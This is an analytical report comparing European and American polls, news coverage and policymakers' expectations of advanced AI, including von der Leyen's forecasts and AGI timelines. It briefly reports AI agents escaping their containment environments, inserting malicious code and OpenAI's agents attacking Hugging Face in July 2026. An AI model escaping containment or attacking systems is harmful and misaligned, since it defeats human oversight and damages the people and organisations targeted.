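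About half of Americans and French people thought that AI company employees who warn of extinction believe what they say, while around a quarter thought the warnings were marketing. Sincerity is hard to verify, but there is some evidence for the more common view. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of large American AI companies signed a letter asking for international coordination and a slower pace, which would be an unusual way to market their employers' products. Some people in the industry are still sceptical. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish-American AI company Legora, thinks that much of the talk is marketing that exaggerates what the models can do.

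The only polling on the speed of progress is American. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll found that few Americans expected AI at the level of human experts to lead quickly to superhuman AI. The forecasters with the earliest dates, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assume that it would. Most Americans did not share this assumption, and they may turn out to be right. Although the United States has the most frightened public, that fear evidently does not come from following the forecasters' argument.

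### How much regulation people want

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI even before the September warnings. In the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

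British opinion is similar. Opinium found that 69 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 6 per cent wanted less. In the EU, more than eight in ten respondents to the Eurobarometer survey on AI at work thought AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace. That is a narrower demand than keeping AI under human control, so the similar percentages do not show equal support for regulating frontier models.

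Almost everyone will agree to safety if it seems to have no drawbacks, so questions that state a trade-off are more informative. In the study by King's College London, two-thirds of Britons said that AI companies should be closely regulated even if this slowed development. In the United States, Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But a careful approach does not necessarily mean falling behind. When Public First said explicitly that the country might fall behind, nearly half of Trump voters would not accept that risk.

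Americans are also split over whether to regulate AI with other countries. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51 per cent of voters favoured coordination and 49 per cent preferred the United States to act independently. Six in ten Democrats took one side and six in ten Republicans took the other. This matters for a pause because an American pause without China would have a very different effect from a joint one. POLITICO did not specify which kind it was asking about.

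### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States, China and their own country to regulate AI effectively. Poushter and colleagues report that a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The EU's lead did not depend on its own citizens, as the median trusting it was 54 per cent in the nine member states surveyed and 48 per cent in the other countries.

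Among people in EU countries, Germans and the Dutch trusted the EU most to regulate AI, while the French, Greeks, Italians and Poles trusted it least. Europeans who supported right-wing populist parties trusted the EU less than other Europeans did and were more inclined to trust the United States. People tend to trust a regulator they like for other reasons, so a Pole's answer may reflect her opinion of the EU more than her opinion of the AI Act.

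Trust in national governments varied even more. Most people across the 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI, but in Greece only 22 per cent did, the lowest share in the survey. Greeks therefore had little confidence in either authority that could protect them. Americans were nearly evenly divided, with 44 per cent trusting their country and 47 per cent distrusting it. Trust was 54 per cent among Republicans and 36 per cent among Democrats. Pew surveyed them in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, and people often trust a government more when their own party runs it. By October 2026, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

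These results partly support the idea that Europeans worry less because they expect the law to protect them. Germany and the Netherlands, where trust in the EU was highest, were less concerned about AI in 2025 than the four least trusting countries, though France was only a point above the Netherlands. The link also exists among individuals, since people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. But people who see little danger may simply find it easier to believe that regulators can handle it.

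Pew asked about trust again in 2026, this time in 12 different places, most of them middle-income countries such as Bangladesh, Peru and Ghana, and none of them in Europe. A median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, 35 per cent the United States and 34 per cent the EU (Pew Research Center, 2026). Because the places were different, and people in middle-income countries generally view China more favourably than people in rich ones do, these figures do not show that the EU lost 19 points or that China overtook it. Pew's latest figures on whether Europeans trust the EU to regulate AI are still those from spring 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents carried out their attack.

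## How news media in Europe and the United States cover advanced AI

Most people hear about new AI models from journalists, not from developers' technical documents, so what Europeans understand about AI depends partly on their news media. Some critics say European media ignore or dismiss progress in frontier AI, while others say media everywhere repeat the companies' hype. Researchers have compared European and American newspapers several times, but mostly using articles published before 2025, when the best models could do far less.

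### How AI news reaches Europe

More than half of the topics behind peaks in news coverage of AI between January 2023 and October 2024 involved American technology companies. Examples include the release of GPT-4 and the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive. This finding comes from Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), who used software to sort 293,729 articles from mainstream online media by topic for *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the European Commission and the European Parliament. None of the topics was about a European AI developer. The EU appeared mainly as a regulator, and Greece appeared once, for using AI to find undeclared swimming pools. The articles came from media around the world, so the list may understate how much French newspapers write about Mistral, a French AI developer.

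News agencies often send the same text of a story from the United States to many outlets, where editors shorten it, translate it and look for a local angle. Details can be lost in this process. For example, The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu on POLITICO's September 2026 poll about extreme risk. The text under the headline said that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", when it should have said "at least moderate risk". More than half of these respondents had chosen a level above moderate. Similar errors can occur in European outlets, which also rely on agency reports.

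Local editors can also add useful context. 444.hu, for example, told its readers that Pew conducted its interviews before the attack by OpenAI's agents. No study seems to follow AI stories from the original announcement to European readers, so nobody knows whether such additions are more common than the losses.

### An illustration: six headlines about one poll

POLITICO's poll shows how much the wording can vary. These six headlines are an illustration, not a representative sample.

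In the United States, the technology site Futurism published Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive site, also put industry "corruption" in the headline of *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, teased what most people think AI "could do" to humanity. In France, Clubic wrote that a majority of French people saw a real risk of humanity's destruction. Digi24 wrote in its Romanian headline, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, that panic about AI is spreading globally. The Greek site topontiki.gr, working from the same POLITICO article, called it worry.

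The words "terrified" and "panicking" both exaggerate Public First's poll, which asked how large the risk was. A person who called the risk "moderate" may have been quite calm. One of the words comes from an American outlet and the other from an EU outlet. The headlines differ more clearly in whose opinions they describe. Futurism, Common Dreams and Clubic each chose their own country's result. Public First had not polled Romania or Greece, and the outlets there wrote about opinion worldwide.

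### What the transatlantic comparisons found

Much research on AI news covers a single country. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) lists, for example, studies of British headlines and of five Spanish newspapers. Duberry and Hamidi's *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), an early transatlantic comparison, found American coverage more optimistic than pessimistic and European coverage more balanced. Its sample was 35 articles, and the New York Times was the only American newspaper included.

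For a larger comparison, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected 1,682 headlines about AI published between June 2022 and May 2023 by one national and one regional newspaper in each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. They scored each headline for "AI anxiety" using nine features. A headline scored higher if, for instance, it made AI the subject of the sentence, described it as doing something human, referred to the future or mentioned a danger such as AI escaping control.

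The Manchester Evening News, the Guardian and the New York Times had the highest scores, and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Le Monde and La Voz de Galicia had the lowest. This roughly matches YouGov's finding that English-speaking publics are more negative about AI, though the San Francisco Chronicle ranked below the regional papers from France and Germany. The features also fit together poorly as a single measure, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Some of them, such as readability and the number of pronouns, may differ between languages regardless of a newspaper's attitude to AI.

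A more serious problem with using the index today is that Sanguinetti and Palomo treat the idea of AI as autonomous as a misconception. That was easier to defend when ChatGPT mostly answered questions. A 2026 headline saying that AI agents had attacked a company would have been accurate, but the index would have scored it high on anxiety.

The best recent figures on which topics the news covers compare only the United States and Britain. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected online articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles that described harm from AI and sort the harms into seven categories. They checked samples by hand and found that the model usually agreed with them. The table shows the percentage of these articles that mentioned each type of risk. An article can mention several.

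| Type of risk | United States (7,983 articles) | Britain (2,114 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Unsafe or unreliable AI | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9.2 | 10.9 |

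The British articles mentioned misuse more often, by a margin far too large to be chance. The gaps in the other categories are all below two percentage points. The first category, where the two countries are nearly level, includes jobs and inequality but also data centres' energy use and weak regulation, so the figures do not isolate coverage of jobs. They do not isolate coverage of extreme risk either, because "unsafe or unreliable AI" includes both a model that escapes human control and one that gives a wrong answer.

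Coverage differed more among American outlets than between American and British ones. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from centre-right outlets and 26 per cent of those from outlets further right. In the safety category, Allaham and colleagues found that outlets on the right concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while those on the left concentrated on weaknesses such as easily broken safeguards. An American's choice of news site may therefore affect what she reads about AI more than switching to the British press would. But the researchers could retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and 38 per cent of the British articles came from the Guardian.

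Negative coverage of AI can also reflect a negative tone in the news generally. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) tested this with 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles about AI had a 33 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent for those from the other regions. But they were less likely to be negative than North American articles on other subjects, for which the chance was 41 per cent.

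North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than other news to carry a cautionary message. The gap fell to 5 points once the researchers adjusted for negative tone, but this adjustment may remove too much, because a warning about AI can itself make an article negative. Still, the comparison with other news is valuable, and none of the three transatlantic studies has one. Without it, we can't tell whether the Guardian's coverage is more anxious than Le Monde's about AI in particular or across all topics.

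### Who speaks, and in what tone

Most interpretations of AI in news coverage come from journalists rather than the people they quote. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, analysed 1,588 articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and recorded who offered each interpretation. Journalists accounted for 63 per cent, business for 13, scientists for 12 and politicians for 3. The study pools the four countries and ends in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

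The study also gives reason to be cautious about automated research. When Zai and colleagues analysed the articles with software, the politicians' share rose to 33 per cent, because the program counted people whom the articles only mentioned. Human coders also found that articles presenting AI as progress were mostly favourable to it, while the software found more unfavourable ones.

The same caution applies to the results from Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues, whose software rated coverage as mostly positive and less than 30 per cent as negative. Many of the positive headlines were about start-ups receiving investment or winning prizes, and many of the negative ones were about insolvencies. Positive coverage of a company's funding need not include a view on where AI is heading. The study also found that media in EU countries particularly emphasised policy and regulation, which fits the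 EU's role in the events they covered.

Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes a study of 2025 coverage in which Carma, a commercial media-analysis company, analysed 12,000 articles. Carma rated 57 per cent of coverage worldwide as positive and described Europe as cautious. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. They may be more visible now than in the period that Zai and colleagues studied, which would mean that readers hear more from people with a financial interest in AI. However, the two studies measured visibility too differently to show a trend.

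### Where people get their news

Newspaper articles are only part of what people see, so a study of Le Monde's headlines cannot show what a young French person learns about AI from videos. According to Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 52 per cent of people worldwide got news from television and 51 per cent directly from news websites and apps, down from 64 and 63 per cent in 2021. Social and video networks had overtaken both. The University of Oxford, where the institute is based, reports that trust in news was at a ten-year low.

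Some people now get their news from AI chatbots, so they may learn about OpenAI's latest model from ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a Reuters Institute survey of about 2,000 people in each of Britain, France, Denmark, the United States, Argentina and Japan, found that weekly use of generative AI had risen from 18 to 34 per cent in a year. The share using it to get news had doubled, but only to 6 per cent. The broader 2026 report put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 per cent, up from 7 a year earlier. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* adds that 44 per cent of active users trusted this news, and only 4 per cent regularly clicked through to the sources.

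These surveys are about news in general. There seems to be no survey of where Europeans and Americans learn about AI, or how well they think journalists cover it. Low trust in the news could mean that readers discount stories about AI, but this is a guess.

### Do European media ignore frontier AI or hype it?

European newspapers wrote much more about AI after ChatGPT launched. In Sanguinetti and Palomo's sample, the number of headlines about AI rose from 273 in the six months before the launch to 1,409 in the six months after, with sharp increases in all five countries. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and La Voz de Galicia only about doubled their coverage, because they had already been writing a lot about AI. The French papers had relatively few headlines, yet awareness of AI in Pew's 2025 survey was highest in France, so headline counts are a poor guide to public awareness.

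Some evidence suggests that attention later faded. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues found that coverage had nearly halved by March 2025, while models were improving faster than before. But they searched for terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model", and journalists may have started to write "AI" or "agents" instead. The figure is also for media worldwide and doesn't show what the remaining articles were about.

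The opposite complaint is that the media repeat companies' hype, which some scientists also say of EU policy. Business voices are prominent in the news, but newspapers do more than pass on their claims. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023, which found more nuanced and critical reporting than the complaint suggests. *Disappointment or hype?* found that three leading American dailies were generally cautious. Their tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, so hype seems to get through most easily in those articles.

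The caution in those American dailies included an emphasis on everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Critics of hype would praise that emphasis, but critics who think the public does not see what is coming would consider it a failure, in this case by American newspapers. A newspaper can fairly be accused of both hype and shortsightedness if it repeats a company's claims about its current product and ignores where the technology is going.

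Both complaints are about accuracy, so measuring tone cannot settle either. An enthusiastic article is correct if the model does what its developer says, while a sceptical one is wrong if it calls a task impossible after a model has done it. Gloomy coverage can also repeat a company's message, as when newspapers reported that Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace.

No study seems to test both complaints on the same European and American outlets. A new study could start with about twenty developments that outsiders have documented, such as METR's measurements or the attack by OpenAI's agents. Researchers would collect coverage of them from newspapers, broadcasters and popular video channels in the United States, Britain and several EU countries. Native speakers would check whether each outlet reported each development, whether it overstated or understated it, and whether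 it quoted anyone independent of the company. They would do the same for other science news, to see whether any failing was specific to AI. Researchers could then ask each outlet's audience which of the developments they had heard of.

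## What European and American policymakers expect from AI

Politicians and officials state their expectations of AI in speeches, planning papers and sometimes surveys. Speeches are imperfect evidence of belief, because speakers usually want something, such as a budget or a law, and may choose a forecast that helps them get it. But speeches are public and dated, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened later.

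### Von der Leyen's forecast of May 2025

In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that during negotiations over the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She went on, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

She was talking about budget rules. The EU plans its spending seven years ahead, and she complained that it commits 90 per cent of the current budget from the start and keeps less than 4 per cent flexible. She cited AI, floods and heatwaves as things nobody could have planned for. Immediately after giving the date, she said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. Her argument for flexibility relied only on the point that forecasts can change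 drastically within a few years, so the new date didn't have to be right, and giving it confidently fits poorly with that argument.

Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and AI companies, she said that "some" expected models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By May, she had changed "some expect" to "we expect". Commentators then made the claim stronger. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, reported her as saying that AI would reach human levels of reasoning in 2026. A model can approach human reasoning without reaching it, so part of the criticism addressed a claim she had not made.

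### The Commission's sources and the scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the basis of the forecast under the EU's rules on access to documents. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher at the University of Montreal; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Sam Altman of OpenAI; and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia.

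The ICCL then published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. It had 73 signatories from Europe, Britain and North America at first, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. In a part of the letter reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the signatories call the executives' predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also argued that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Their practical concern was that the Commission both regulates AI companies and buys AI systems, so its staff must be able to judge those companies' claims.

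The signatories named Amodei, Huang and Altman as the Commission's sources but left out Bengio, who does not run an AI company. The charge that the Commission had only repeated marketing was therefore too strong. But three of the four people the Commission named sell AI or the chips it runs on, which is a weak basis for a date.

The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT (RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*). The Commission replied that its staff use AI in their daily work under human oversight. The link raises the possibility that someone looked for sources only when the ICCL asked, to justify a forecast that had been made without them, though it does not show that the sources were bad.

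A Commission spokesperson defended a milder claim than von der Leyen's. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, but that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. This position is sensible and would have been enough to support the budget argument, but it is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's words "we expect".

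### Has hype shaped EU policy?

*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), written by two of the letter's backers, argues that such speculation had already moved from speeches into policy. Its best example is the Commission's AI Continent plan, which describes the next generation of frontier models as a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". It also criticises the Apply AI strategy, which asks organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions.

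They list what they see as the consequences of hype. The Commission's own chatbot project, GPT@EC, will cost about €7 million over three years. It runs on cloud contracts under which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, though data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

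Most of these costs have little to do with forecasts of AGI. The cloud payments began before ChatGPT existed, and whether an office chatbot is worth €7 million depends on how well it drafts and summarises documents now. Someone could support the chatbot or call the data centres a waste of electricity whether they expect AGI in 2028 or decades from now. The quotation from the AI Continent plan shows that the Commission expected rapid progress, but not that it would have spent less if it had expected slower progress.

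Belief in rapid progress can also lead officials to regulate more strictly. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, notes that von der Leyen had urged AI companies to adopt a code of conduct in 2023. Bengio signed a different letter to her, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, they asked the Commission to make full use of its powers under the AI Act over the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission therefore hears from academics who think it overestimates AI and from others who want it to treat powerful AI as a serious danger.

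### How the forecast fared in 2026

Von der Leyen did not say what she meant by "approach" or "human reasoning", so her forecast can't be called simply right or wrong. If she meant solving problems whose answers can be checked, the forecast was good, and AI reached that level in mathematics even sooner than she predicted, with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad two months after her speech. The scientists published their letter four months after those results, which makes their claim that no data supported the forecast look weak. Progress on measurable tasks remained fast in 2026.

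Von der Leyen's forecast looks much worse on work that needs judgement, which METR still found to be a weakness of models in late 2026. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, for instance, and weighing an argument is close to what most people mean by reasoning. If she meant that AI would reason about as well as a person on most subjects in 2026, she was wrong.

Her statement was still much closer to the truth than the earlier expectation of 2050. Calling the executives' predictions mere marketing also looks wrong now, since METR, which sells no models, measured much of the progress itself. Even with the progress of 2026, though, the scientists were right to criticize her source, because the Commission cannot tell when company executives are wrong if it relies on them for the date.

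### The address of September 2026

Von der Leyen returned to the subject on 16 September 2026 in her yearly speech to the European Parliament, *State of the Union 2026 Address*. In the opening, she spoke of the "dizzying speed" of technological change and its effect on jobs and society. She later named AI and climate change as the two issues that would decide Europe's future prosperity and security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

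Her main warning was about hacking. She said models in development would allow it "on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them. She also warned of models that help to build more capable versions of themselves. The early signs of danger she cited were AI agents that had escaped the environments meant to contain them or inserted malicious code. She mentioned the alarm among developers since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

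She said she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", a phrase Amodei had used a few days before. A Reuters report, published by Business Standard as *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), described this as backing for a "pause". But in the passages it quotes, she speaks of slowing down and pacing, not stopping.

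As in 2025, von der Leyen relied on what company executives had told her. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Cori Crider, who heads the Future of Tech Institute, was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale" (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, 2026). The objection is weaker than it was in 2025. The executives were now asking for restraint on their own business, though a company in the lead may benefit if everyone slows down. Von der Leyen could also point to an attack that had already happened, whereas her earlier claim about human-like reasoning was a forecast.

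Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness about the risks but thought Brussels still lacked a credible answer to what it would do if nobody could show that a system was under meaningful human control. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the technology industry to weaken the EU's digital rules.

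### Does Europe need its own frontier models?

In the same speech, von der Leyen said AI had not yet delivered its value. She wanted it to move from the chat window into factories, hospitals, farms and energy grids, and promised initiatives for November. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI*, which carries a report by the German news agency dpa, lists the sectors as health, transport, agriculture and food, modern manufacturing, and defence and space. These hopes are compatible with her warnings, because a model may be dangerous in the hands of a hacker while most hospitals have hardly changed how they work.

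Her larger claim was that Europe did not need to develop frontier AI to gain the most from it. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and people across Western Europe mastered. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from her 2025 address, in which she described European-made AI as "essential for our future independence" (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The shift may be smaller than it sounds, because in 2026 she still wanted more computing power and European AI for national security. A country can want capable models of its own without trying to build the best.

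The comparison with printing is weak because a printer in Venice could build a press without asking anyone in Mainz, while a hospital that uses an American model over the internet depends on the model's owner and the American government for continued access. The French AI and Digital Council described the suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June 2026 as the arrival of a "kill switch" that people had often warned about. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, French MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin said of Mythos that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington was limiting access.

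Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, takes a middle position. She agrees that Europe does not have to win the race to build ever larger models, but argues that expertise at the frontier builds on itself, so Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep any advantage it gains from applying AI. The disagreement is about who will profit from AI and who will control access to it, and people on either side can share the same forecast of how capable AI will become.

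### National leaders and Britain

In 2025, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, went further than the Commission President. Shrishak and Birhane quote him as saying, in a speech about Europe's digital independence, that machines now surpassed humans in intelligence, the quality that had made people unique. He endorsed Huang in the same speech. His claim was wrong as a general statement at the time, because the abilities of that year's models were still far too uneven. If he misled his audience, he did so by overstating what AI could do, whereas European politicians are usually accused of understating it.

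In December 2023, days after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He was sceptical of the law, but his fear of Europe falling behind in the industry only makes sense if he expected AI to become important.

British leaders have shifted their emphasis from AI's risks to its benefits. Before the 2023 AI safety summit, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he added that people need not lose sleep over this yet. In January 2025 his Labour successor, Keir Starmer, presented AI mainly as a way to speed up economic growth and improve public services. They may have expected similar progress in AI, since a prime minister who hopes for growth from it has little reason to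 dwell on losing control of it. Both spoke before the attack on Hugging Face, so their words are a poor guide to what the British government expected by late 2026.

### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration rejected the safety argument long before September 2026. At the Paris summit where von der Leyen first mentioned human-like reasoning, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. As the alarm grew in September 2026, Trump, who had called the risk of extinction a hoax, also wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Von der Leyen and Trump were then openly opposed, and she sided with the heads of American AI companies.

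US officials who oppose slowing AI development may expect as much from AI as officials in Brussels do. As Soares and Jahangir report, they argue that slowing down could hand China an advantage, and the Speaker of the House rejected a pause on those grounds the day before von der Leyen's speech. A lead of a few months over China matters a great deal only if the next models will be powerful. The two groups may instead disagree about whether AI will escape control and whether China would slow down too.

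Another American objection is that regulators would be slow and obstructive. In August 2026, David Sacks, whom Trump chose as his AI adviser in late 2024, claimed that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026). The DMV issues driving licences in many American states, and Americans associate it with tedious bureaucracy. Amodei, answering another critic, wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down.

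Congress had heard both the warning and the proposal for licences years earlier, in May 2023, when Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI could go badly wrong and suggested an agency to license the most powerful models. The Democrat Richard Blumenthal chaired that subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Povaddo (2026), an American polling company, notes that Hawley has since introduced several bills with Blumenthal and another Democrat, Mark Warner, to protect workers and children from harm by AI. Hawley's position shows that Republicans in Congress do not all share the president's view. But a senator can want to protect children from chatbots without having any opinion about self-improving models, so the bills are weak evidence of how fast their sponsors expect AI to advance.

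### What policy professionals told Povaddo

Unlike speeches by a few prominent people, a survey can capture the views of the staff who write the briefings. Povaddo surveyed 301 "public policy experts" online between 6 and 18 January 2026, 151 in the United States and 150 in the EU. It defines these experts as people who shape, influence or analyse public policy in their daily work, which includes advocates and analysts as well as lawmakers and their staff. Povaddo calls the EU group "European", but it does not include Britain.

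The last column, calculated from the sample sizes, shows the gap in percentage points above which chance becomes an unlikely explanation, assuming both samples were random.

| | United States (%) | EU (%) | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an existential threat to humanity | 41 | 29 | 12 | about 11 |
| Support stronger regulation of AI | 92 | 70 | 22 | about 9 |
| AI is hurting their country's labour market now | 57 | 34 | 23 | about 11 |
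| AI is a greater threat to jobs than immigration | 63 | 47 | 16 | about 11 |
| An AI-driven misinformation crisis is likely within one to two years | 87 | 82 | 5 | about 8 |

The gaps on regulation and the labour market are large enough to be statistically significant despite the small sample, but the gap on existential threat would no longer be significant if three of the Americans had answered the other way. Povaddo also asked more than 35 questions and chose which results to publicise. Among that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about two gaps that appear significant.

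The respondents were not a random sample of policymakers, which is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. Povaddo recruited them from its own panel of more than 10,000 policy and business leaders. Its press release does not give the number of legislators among them, their political parties or the share of invited people who took part. If the American half included more campaigners for regulation than the European half, that could explain part of the gap. The EU half averages fewer than six people per member state, too few to describe opinion in any one country. Povaddo also paid for the survey, published the results itself and sells the full report for $500. This does not suggest that the figures are false, but outsiders have little information to check them against.

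The EU already had the AI Act when Povaddo conducted its survey, so a European who was satisfied with the Act could oppose anything stronger, while an American with the same preferences would have wanted much more regulation than the United States had. The result on regulation therefore does not show that American policy professionals want stricter rules than European ones do. Povaddo suggests that the Act may also explain why Europeans were less concerned on several questions, but the survey did not test this.

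European and American policy professionals differ over jobs in the same direction as the public, perhaps because they see the same events or read the same news as everyone else in their country. The lower European figure does not prove ignorance, because respondents were judging their own labour markets, and 34 per cent could be accurate for the EU while 57 per cent was accurate for the United States.

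The question on misinformation is the closest to a dated forecast. More than eight in ten respondents on each side expected a crisis within one to two years, or by January 2028 at the latest. The European respondents were almost as alarmed as the Americans. Povaddo's release does not define "crisis", however, so people may still disagree in 2028 about whether one happened. The survey also took place eight months before von der Leyen's address and about six months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot show whether those events changed the European respondents' minds.

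## The claim that European institutions are unprepared

Von der Leyen has told Europeans to expect rapid progress in AI. Some of her critics expect it too, but doubt that European institutions could cope. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published in December 2025, makes their case in most detail. Six months later, *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) made the same case as a story about the next five years. Daan Juijn, Maximilian Negele and Michiel Bakker worked on both, so the two works are not independent.

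### The case for AGI by 2040

Negele and colleagues based their range for AGI, 2030 to 2040 or earlier, on about 300 English-language studies and reports, and did not build a forecast of their own. The forecasts they found vary enormously. In 2023 Epoch AI had combined many of them into two summaries, one of formal models and one of the judgements of experts and forecasters. The table shows the chance each summary gives that AI will have had an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, which is close to AGI but not identical (percentages):

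| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal models | 8 | 27 | 54 |
| Human judgement | 25 | 57 | 88 |

The formal models put the chance of AGI by 2040 between 8 and 27 per cent, so if they are right, AGI by then is unlikely. Newer forecasts predict that it will arrive sooner. In 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus thought AGI was about 50 years away, but by late 2024 they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2031. Epoch AI's summaries also predate the reasoning models of 2024. "Plausible" is still a vague word, since it can describe a one-in-five or a four-in-five chance.

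Negele and colleagues then look for anything that might stop progress before AGI. Developers had increased the computing power they use to train the largest models about fivefold a year since 2020. Better methods also halve the computing power needed for a given result roughly every eight months, which nearly triples efficiency each year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about 15-fold a year.

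Text could run out first, because by late 2024 developers were already using most of the good text on the internet. Negele and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning eases the shortage. A model attempts a hard problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns by comparing good and bad attempts. This works only where answers can be checked, and Negele and colleagues concede that the skills may transfer poorly to other tasks. That possibility looks more important since METR found in late 2026 that models were still weak at work that calls for judgement.

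Electricity and money are the other possible limits. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total power capacity, and investors might want to see returns before they pay for more. Negele and colleagues think growth in computing power may slow for these reasons, but they cite experts who still expect that, before 2030, training runs will be about 1,000 times larger than the biggest of 2025.

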